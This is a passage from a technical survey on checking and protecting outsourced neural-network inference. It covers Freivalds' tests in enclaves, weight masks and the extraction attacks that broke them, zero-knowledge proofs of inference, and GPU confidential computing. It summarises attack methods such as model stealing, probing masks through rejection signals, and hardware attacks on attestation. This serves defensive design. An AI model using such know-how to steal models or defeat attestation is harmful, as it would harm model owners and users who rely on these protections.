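When the enclave sends x and the host returns xM + e, the two sides of the check differ by e·s. The host knows M and the x it received, masked or not, so it already knows e. In exact arithmetic, the host can therefore learn only about s from the verdict, and nothing about W or the mask. Its chance of success after q wrong results is still at most q/|S|ᵏ.

This would change if the enclave unmasked the result first and then rejected any output outside the layer's usual range. If the host changed the 10 in the masked result to 12, dividing by the secret scale of 2 would give 6, which is plausible. If the host changed it to 11, the division would give 56 modulo 101, which the enclave might reject. Whether the enclave rejected a change would then depend on the scale. Running Freivalds' test on the masked result first avoids this, because the enclave rejects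 both changes with high probability before it uses the scale.

Known-answer inputs reveal more to the host than a check vector does, because the host sees every test input. Saini and colleagues showed that the host can learn to recognize these inputs.

Timing and memory access can also leak information. If an enclave puts the outputs back in order by looking up each one's position, the order in which it reads memory depends on the secret permutation. A host that can observe the processor's cache might recover some of that order. The enclave can instead rearrange the outputs with a fixed sequence of reads and writes, which takes more work.

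### How checking protects a mask

A host can return false results to learn about a mask. If it adds an error to one entry of a masked product and the enclave doesn't notice, unmasking moves the error to a different position and changes its size. The new position depends on the mask's permutation and the new size on its scale, so the network's final answer may carry information about both. Ordinary queries would not reveal this information. If the enclave checks every result, the host nearly always gets only an error symbol, whichever entry it changed.

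Without the check, a dishonest host could learn something from how its errors changed the final answer, which it receives unmasked. *SLIP-SEC* argues that the host learns nothing extra because every message it receives looks like random noise, but this is true only of the masked inputs it receives between layers.

The trusted module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* guards against the same danger by withholding all output until the check passes. After any failure, it abandons the session's one-time secrets.

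Holding back outputs matters most when an enclave delays its checks to save time. If the enclave sends out the next layer's input before checking the current result, a false result can affect a message to the host before the enclave detects it. A fresh random mask hides that effect, but a reused one may not.

Checking results does not protect the weights if the mask is weak, because the host can study M indefinitely while returning only correct results.

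### Which claims have held up

In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested how well several systems hide a model. These included Soter, which multiplies the weights it sends out by secret numbers, and ShadowNet, which scrambles and reorders the weights of its convolutional layers. The attacker started with a public model of the same design and copied in whatever weights it could recover from the GPU. It then trained this copy on the victim model's outputs for a small set of queries, less than 1% the size of the training set.

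On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a stolen copy of one image classifier was 76.9% accurate when Soter protected the original and 83.6% accurate when ShadowNet did. The original was 83.7% accurate, and a copy made by an attacker who could only send queries was 24.4% accurate. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the stolen copies were 3.76 times as accurate as the query-only copies under Soter and 4.28 times as accurate under ShadowNet, the same as with no protection.

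With the same classifier on another dataset, the copies reached only 37.6% and 36.0%, while the original scored 76.6%. Even so, the attacker gained much more under either mask than query access would have provided. Zhang and colleagues also recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights. Shen and colleagues had found Soter's protection comparable to keeping the whole model in the enclave. The two groups' findings may differ because Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a public model.

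Saini and colleagues' attack on reused masks targeted the design of TransLinkGuard, which reorders a language model's weights. The attack does not need a similar public model. Later masks have also failed. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak's designers had proposed it after showing that five earlier masks leaked.

A practical mask has to be simple, because removing it must take the enclave much less work than doing the outsourced multiplication itself. Cryptographic obfuscation, which aims to hide a whole program while leaving it usable, does not rely on a simple mask but is far too slow. *SLIP-SEC* cites an estimate that an obfuscated AND function on 32 bits would occupy 11.6 GB and take 77 seconds to evaluate.

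*SLIP* (2024) introduced the split that *SLIP-SEC* formalizes. It never gives the secret part to the host, so it doesn't need to disguise it. The paper reports no loss of accuracy but leaves measuring the delay in a practical implementation to later work. The protection depends on the exposed remainder of the model being of little use to a thief, which the security proof assumes.

The main systems compare as follows:

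| System | Does it hide the weights from the host? | Does it check results? | Does the claim still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | No | Yes, with Freivalds' test | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| DarKnight | No | Yes, with an extra encoded input | Yes, if at least one GPU is honest and has the right weights |
| ShadowNet | It tries to, by scrambling and reordering them | No | No, Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the weights |
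| Soter | It tries to, by scaling most layers and keeping the rest in the enclave | Yes, with known-answer inputs | No, the weights leak and a host can recognize the tests |
| TSQP | It tries to, by disguising them | Yes, with known-answer inputs | Not for the check, which has the same flaw as Soter's |
| TransLinkGuard | It tries to, by reordering them | No | No, Saini and colleagues recovered the order and the weights |
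| SLIP | It keeps the most important part in the trusted side | Yes, with Freivalds' test in *SLIP-SEC* | Yes for the protocol with fresh masks, if the exposed part is of little use |

No system in the table both gives the GPU a disguised copy of nearly the whole model and has a check that still works. The failures came from the masks and the known-answer inputs, not from Freivalds' test. An enclave could add that test to ShadowNet or TransLinkGuard to check results reliably, but the weights would still leak.

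Zhang and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by giving the GPU only public weights. Their system, TEESlice, starts with a public model, leaves it unchanged, and trains small private additions that run inside the enclave. Stolen copies were on average only 1.23 times as accurate as copies made from queries alone, and the enclave did less than a tenth of the computation that earlier systems needed for similar security. The precomputed check would work for the public part without masking its weights. However, the owner has to design and train the model this way from the start, and the tests covered image classifiers, not large language models.

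### When the client may not see the weights

Often the provider that runs the machine owns the weights, and the client isn't allowed to see them. Slalom then needs no weight mask, since the provider's GPU can hold the plain model. The enclave checks the GPU's results on the client's behalf, and attestation shows the client which checking program the enclave runs. The client learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.

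If the GPU has built-in protection, the enclave can rely on that instead. *FlashProve-Next* cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the protection lowered throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one request.

In either case, the client has to trust the hardware, and a provider with physical access could attack it with a method such as DDRop. A client who distrusts the provider may therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on hardware.

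She also has to know which model the provider has committed to, because the commitment doesn't show that the weights are any good. *FlashProve-Next* cites work on "hollow" models, in which a provider commits to a nominally large network but fills much of it with zeros or simple patterns that take little computation. With both attested enclaves and cryptographic proofs, someone she trusts has to link the commitment to the advertised model, for example by testing the committed model and publishing the results.

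### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince a client that an answer came from the committed weights without revealing anything else about them. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once and then generates a proof for an answer. The client can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having to trust an enclave or a chip manufacturer.

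The difficulty is that proving an answer takes the provider a lot of computation. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves answers from the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. According to *FlashProve-Next*, its proofs take about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as fast serving software takes to process the prompt.

Solberg reports in *Sable* (2026) that each FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a window of 1,024 tokens, although a looser optional test covers every token of a reply. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as complete. Its hidden commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

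Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token, the stopping rule and the random sampling. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof was 134.8 MiB and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Across three models, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals some values that depend on the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable therefore suits open models, or auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

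*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the work far more by revealing a small part of the computation for the client to check. For Llama 2 7B, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate values and less than 0.01 milliseconds to open one of them. zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference. However, the proof has to include the weights for the part being checked, so the method doesn't work if the client may not see any weights. Its security depends on cryptography and on an assumption about how neural networks behave.

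### What FlashProve-Next changes

FlashProve and Sable prove a whole-number version of the model. Sable's top choice of token matched that of the usual 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. *FlashProve-Next* instead checks the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran:

1. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule. The commitment is called model_id and can serve any number of proofs.
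2. While the model answers, the serving software records intermediate values. The provider commits to these values once the answer is complete.
3. A random draw selects some blocks of the computation and some of the generated tokens.
4. The proof shows that the selected blocks are correct within a rounding tolerance and that the selected tokens follow the sampling rule. It hides the weights, the hidden instructions and the model's private reasoning.

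The random draw reduces the work but weakens the guarantee. By default, the proof guards against a provider that gets at least half of the computation wrong. If half is wrong, 105 random samples all miss the errors with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with probability about 2⁻⁴¹. The guarantee does not cover a provider that falsifies just under half of the computation in every answer. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% takes about 6.6 times as many samples for the same chance of missing the errors.

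*FlashProve-Next* is therefore designed to catch a provider that saves money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model, which makes most blocks wrong. It explicitly doesn't protect against a provider that does all the work and then changes a few words. Slalom's check would almost always catch even a single wrong result, but only if the enclave is secure.

*FlashProve-Next* also addresses a leak that resembles the accept-or-reject signal between an enclave and its host. If rounding errors sometimes prevented an honest provider from producing a proof, the client could learn about the hidden values by noting which answers lacked one, even if such failures were rare, given enough queries. The system therefore calculates tolerances that every honest computation should meet, and it rejected no honest result in 1.85 million tested blocks of matrix arithmetic. The design also requires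 that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on anything secret, so the newest version pads every proof to exactly 8 MiB.

The prover is still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, a proof with 153 samples took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer. FlashProve's figure of 71 to 93 times isn't directly comparable because it counts only the time to process the prompt. *FlashProve-Next* suggests proving at most 1% of answers, selected at random after the provider has committed to all of them. Its tests with a four-billion-parameter model used only six samples, far too few for the stated guarantee. Proving complete answers from much larger closed models remains future work.

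### VECODI on microcontrollers

The microcontrollers in sensors and medical devices, which may have only tens of kilobytes of protected memory, are far too limited for proofs of this kind. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2026) protects both the model and the result on such a device by isolating the computation. The processor runs the whole model, so there are no accelerator results to check.

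VECODI uses TrustZone-M, the microcontroller version of ARM's TrustZone. It runs the model and the inference program in ordinary memory, which a small program in the secure world locks against the rest of the device. Putting them in the secure world would take too much memory, and a bug in the inference program could expose everything else there. This design reduced the trusted code in the secure world by 95.64% compared with earlier designs.

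An inference works as follows:

1. The model's owner installs the model and the inference program, and gives a customer permission to run it a limited number of times.
2. The customer sends the device a request for one inference.
3. The device reads its sensor directly, so other software can't substitute false data, and runs the model.
4. The secure world produces a proof that ties the result to this request, program and model.
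5. A verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights or the sensor data.

Anyone who can query a model often enough can train a copy on its answers, even if the weights never leak. Masking can't prevent this, so the number of inferences is limited. VECODI leaves the owner to choose the limit.

On a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q development board, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds to each inference, or 0.07%. Cryptographic proofs add far more overhead, but the protection relies on stronger assumptions. The verifier has to trust the secure world and the model's owner, and a bug in the model owner's inference program could still produce a wrong result with a valid proof. Kiri and colleagues consider an attacker who copies the device's flash memory, but they exclude side channels, deliberately induced hardware faults and invasive changes to the chip, which is a significant limit when the device's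 owner can take it apart.

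## Choosing a check, setting its parameters and handling a failure

A designer can usually choose a check by answering six questions about the host, the model and the hardware. The order of the questions matters because an early answer can rule out checks that would otherwise seem suitable.

1. Who might tamper with the results? If the only concern is faulty hardware, a fixed checksum or a second run on another device catches many errors and needs no secrets. If the host might cheat, the check has to depend on secret random numbers. If the host might also attack the processor that protects the enclave, no check inside the enclave is enough. The user then needs to check results on her own computer, as in Maverick, or rely on cryptographic proofs.
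2. Does every answer have to be correct? If so, the enclave needs Freivalds' test, or a variant of it, for every product it outsources. If it only has to catch a host that cheats often, for example by running a cheaper model, it can recompute a random sample, but it will miss most one-off changes.
3. Are the weights fixed? Fixed weights allow the precomputed check. If the weights keep changing, as in training, the enclave can test whole batches or recompute some of the steps. For attention, the enclave either does the computation itself or checks it the way VeriAttn does.
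4. Is the arithmetic exact? An 8-bit model allows an exact test modulo a prime. A floating-point model needs the Gaussian variant with a measured tolerance, and small errors will pass. If the 8-bit version answers nearly as well, it is the better choice against a hostile host.
5. How much protected memory is free? For the 224 weight matrices in Llama 3 8B's layers, one set of precomputed vectors contains 1.2 million numbers, or about 10 MB at eight bytes each. The 8-bit weights take up about 7 GB. An enclave without 10 MB to spare can encrypt and authenticate the vectors and store them outside, as Tramèr and Boneh do with the precomputed values for their masks.
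6. Are there several devices with different owners? Only then does comparing their results protect against a cheating owner. This is mainly useful for steps that have no efficient check of their own.

For example, a company might serve an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B from a rented server with an ordinary GPU. If it distrusts the server's owner, needs every answer to be correct and never changes the weights, it should use the precomputed check for the weight matrices and handle attention separately. Slalom's prime of about 17 million would be too small, because the longest sums contain 14,336 products of 8-bit numbers and can reach 235 million. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 is more than large enough, and a single check vector with entries drawn from its whole range has a soundness error of about 2⁻⁶¹.

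### The lifetime error budget

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, so the enclave runs 224 checks per token, or 224 billion over a billion tokens. The simplest way to bound the chance that any wrong result passes is the union bound, which multiplies the number of checks by the soundness error of each. The bound is about 0.2 with 40 bits per check and about 2 in 10 million with 60 bits.

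The bound of 0.2 applies if the host falsifies all 224 billion results and the enclave keeps running even as it rejects nearly all of them. If the enclave stops permanently at the first failed check, only the host's first wrong result counts, and the bound falls to about 1 in a trillion, however many tokens the enclave has already produced.

In practice, the operator will want to restart the service after a failure, which gives the host more attempts. The bound grows in proportion to their number:

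| What the host does | Chance of success with 40 bits | With 60 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifies all 224 billion results while the enclave carries on | at most 0.2 | at most 2 in 10 million |
| Makes one attempt an hour for ten years | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 13 trillion |
| Makes one attempt, after which the enclave stops for good | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion billion |

A designer can also work backwards from a target risk. If she allows for a million attempts and accepts one chance in a billion that any succeeds, she needs a soundness error of at most 10⁻¹⁵, or about 50 bits of soundness.

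The host can try several wrong results per restart. If a server handles 64 requests at once with the same check vector, it could receive 64 wrong results before it reacts to the first. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, any failure therefore blocks every output still pending in the session, so the host would gain nothing if one of the 64 wrong results passed the check.

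Adding bits takes little computation. Each check vector provides 20 bits, so going from 40 to 60 bits requires a third vector. This adds 2.6 million multiplications per token, compared with the 7 billion needed to compute the 224 products.

### Responding to a failure

When a check fails, the enclave should do the following:

1. Withhold the output, along with any other output that depends on the same secrets, and give the host only a generic error.
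2. Erase the check vectors, everything computed from them and any unused masks, and draw new ones.
3. Retry the request, on another GPU if there is one.
4. If the retry fails too, compute the product itself or return an error to the user.

The enclave can compute one product in a tolerable time, but computing all 224 could take more than eight seconds per token at the single-thread speed that Saini and colleagues measured. It can therefore recompute a product after an occasional fault but can't replace a GPU that always fails.

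Retries are risky when a model's output is random, as it is for most language models. Suppose the host can see each answer and wants one that the model produces 10% of the time. If every retry makes new random choices, the host can force a failure whenever it sees a different answer. With ten tries, it has a 65% chance of getting the answer it wants, even though every check works correctly. The enclave should therefore use the same random seed for word choice in every retry. The user's software can send this seed with the request so that a restart doesn't erase it. Each retry still needs new check vectors and masks.

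The pattern of errors can help distinguish a fault from an attack. The enclave finds the error by recomputing the failed product from a correct copy of the weights and subtracting it from the GPU's result. An error that disappears on a retry suggests a temporary fault. A damaged weight changes one output by an amount proportional to one input. In the layer whose weight matrix has rows (1, 4) and (2, −1), changing the −1 to 0 raises the second output by the second input, which is 3 for the input (2, 3) and 1 for (1, 1). Such errors occur on only one GPU and usually end when the operator reloads the weights or replaces the card.

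An attack is more likely if failures are concentrated on particular customers or questions, or if the errors cancel, as when the host returns (9, 4) instead of (8, 5). Although a careful attacker can imitate a fault, the diagnosis can help the operator decide whether to replace a GPU or leave the provider.

### False alarms and deliberate failures

In exact arithmetic, every rejection means that something went wrong. With a tolerance, some rejections are false alarms, and at 224 checks per token even a low false-alarm rate matters. If one check in a million raised a false alarm, the enclave would stop about every 4,500 tokens. To stop at most once per million tokens, it needs a false-alarm rate below 1 in 224 million checks.

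Testing for such a low false-alarm rate is feasible. If the checks were independent, about 670 million checks of honestly computed results without a false alarm would establish the rate with 95% confidence. Generating three million tokens involves that many checks. The test prompts should resemble real ones.

Frequent false alarms also hide attacks. If a service has ten a day, nobody is likely to notice that an eleventh alarm was a failed attempt to cheat. The operator should count every rejection as an attempt to cheat when working out the error budget.

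A host can also cause failures on purpose, hoping that the operator will tire of interruptions and widen the tolerance or turn the check off. It could also block only the answers it dislikes. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* lists this among the attacks it does not prevent. As a remedy, the operator can send a request to a second provider after two failures. This applies on a small scale an idea that Allen and colleagues describe for blockchains, which stay available by running on many computers at once.

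### Mistakes that void the guarantee

The error bounds hold only if the program does what the proofs assume, and small mistakes can undo them.

One such mistake is to start the random number generator from a 32-bit seed, which allows only about 4.3 billion pairs of check vectors. An error passes the check with a given pair if it satisfies two linear equations, so for a result with 4,096 entries the host can find an error that passes with 2,047 of the pairs. That error gets past the enclave with a probability of at least 1 in 2.1 million, instead of 1 in a trillion.

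Restarts can also make randomness predictable. If the enclave reloads its random number generator's state from a file, the host can restore an old copy and make the enclave repeat earlier choices. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* makes the same point about counters that the host stores. After a restart, the enclave needs either a trusted counter that the host can't roll back, or new keys and a new attested session.

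An enclave may also check one copy of a result and use another. The programmer may not notice, because a compiler can turn one read of shared memory in the source code into two. The enclave has to make its own copy of the result before checking it, and then use that copy. Neither a signal that the transfer has finished nor a hash supplied by the host can replace this step.

A developer may leave some layers unchecked. The count of 224 excludes Llama 3 8B's final matrix, which scores each of 128,256 possible tokens. A host that could change those scores could control the answer without changing anything else. Adapters and code that runs only in unusual cases, such as for very long prompts, are also easy to overlook. A developer can find these gaps by corrupting one entry in each type of GPU result, one at a time, and checking whether the enclave stops each time.

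Even a correct program can fail if the host controls the processor's voltage. The Plundervolt attack used this control to cause errors in CPUs, so the enclave's hardware has to prevent the host from moving the voltage or clock outside their safe ranges.

### GPUs with built-in protection

Some GPUs can extend the enclave's protection to their own memory and computation, which makes a separate check largely unnecessary. Nvidia offers this confidential computing mode on the H100 and later GPUs, according to *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running protected workloads on many servers. The enclave is a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and it exchanges only encrypted and authenticated data with the GPU. The GPU keeps the host out of its protected memory and signs a report that it is running in this mode. Unlike Freivalds' test, this mode protects every step of the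 model, including attention, and hides the prompt and the weights.

It also slows the GPU down very little. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4 to 8% on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the newer generation by running the same workloads with protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

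| Workload on B200 GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with patched software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 35 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

The GPU's arithmetic ran at full speed, and the slowdown came from communication. With protection on, each command to start work on the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per generation step, each step took 2.4 times as long. Recording the whole step in advance, so that one command could start it, reduced the ratio to 1.04.

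Slalom loses much more of the GPU's speed. With MobileNet, Tramèr and Boneh's enclave alone processed 16 images a second, and an unprotected GPU processed 900. Slalom was 3.6 times as fast as the enclave alone, so it processed about 58 images a second, or 6% of the GPU's speed. MobileNet is Slalom's worst case and the hardware is old, but a checked GPU is unlikely to come within a few percent of an unchecked GPU's speed.

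### What the user has to trust

A protected GPU is faster, but the user has to trust more hardware. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses TDX and an H100 to certify properties of models, assumes that the processor, its TDX firmware and the GPU all work as designed. Its threat model excludes attackers who tap the memory bus or swap the GPU. An enclave that checks an untrusted GPU depends on the processor in the same way, but not on the GPU.

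Two recent attacks show why a user might not want to trust the GPU. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) describes disturbing a chip's voltage to blow chosen fuses, which turned a restricted 8 GB mining card into the equivalent of an 80 GB A100. The A100 is older than the H100 and the attack did not target confidential computing, but it shows that a card's owner may be able to change settings the manufacturer meant to be permanent. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports on GPUThor, which affects Nvidia workstation GPUs despite the error-correcting memory that Nvidia had recommended as a defense. An attestation report covers a GPU's firmware and configuration, so it would not reveal a flipped bit in the weights. Freivalds' test would very probably catch the resulting error, which is a reason to consider using it even on a protected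 GPU.

Attacks on the processor defeat both approaches. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, uses a device between the memory modules and their slots to record encrypted data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, under a fixed key, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker can recognize repeated values and work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports. Nvidia's scheme relies on the processor's attestation, so TEE.fail also breaks GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported.

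A fix would require new memory-encryption hardware. Intel (2025) considers such physical attacks out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

The parts for the DDRop attack cost about $159. De Meulemeester and colleagues started their own virtual machine on Intel TDX and replaced the record of what it had loaded with that of a legitimate program. The machine then passed attestation regardless of what it was actually running. *TEE Anchor* points out that closely guarded data centers are harder to attack physically, but De Meulemeester and colleagues note that employees, suppliers or law enforcement could still get access.

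Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* redirects the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls, so that the processor never sets up important protections. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

A user can receive a genuine attestation report and still send her data to the wrong machine. *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on seven ways to tie a report to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from showing the user a genuine server's report while receiving her data on another machine.

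### Hardware without built-in protection

Checks by the enclave matter most for accelerators that have no protection of their own. These include Nvidia's data-center GPUs from before the H100, consumer graphics cards and the accelerators in most phones. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on the security of models that run on phones and similar devices. Such devices have little computing power, memory and battery life, and typically isolate the model with software or an enclave. About half of the defenses aimed to protect intellectual property such as the model itself, although only a quarter of the attacks targeted such property.

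The precomputed check suits these devices because it needs little memory and arithmetic. However, it doesn't hide the weights, and a phone's owner has unlimited physical access to the phone. The check therefore works better when the owner wants protection from malicious software on the phone than when a company wants protection from the owner.
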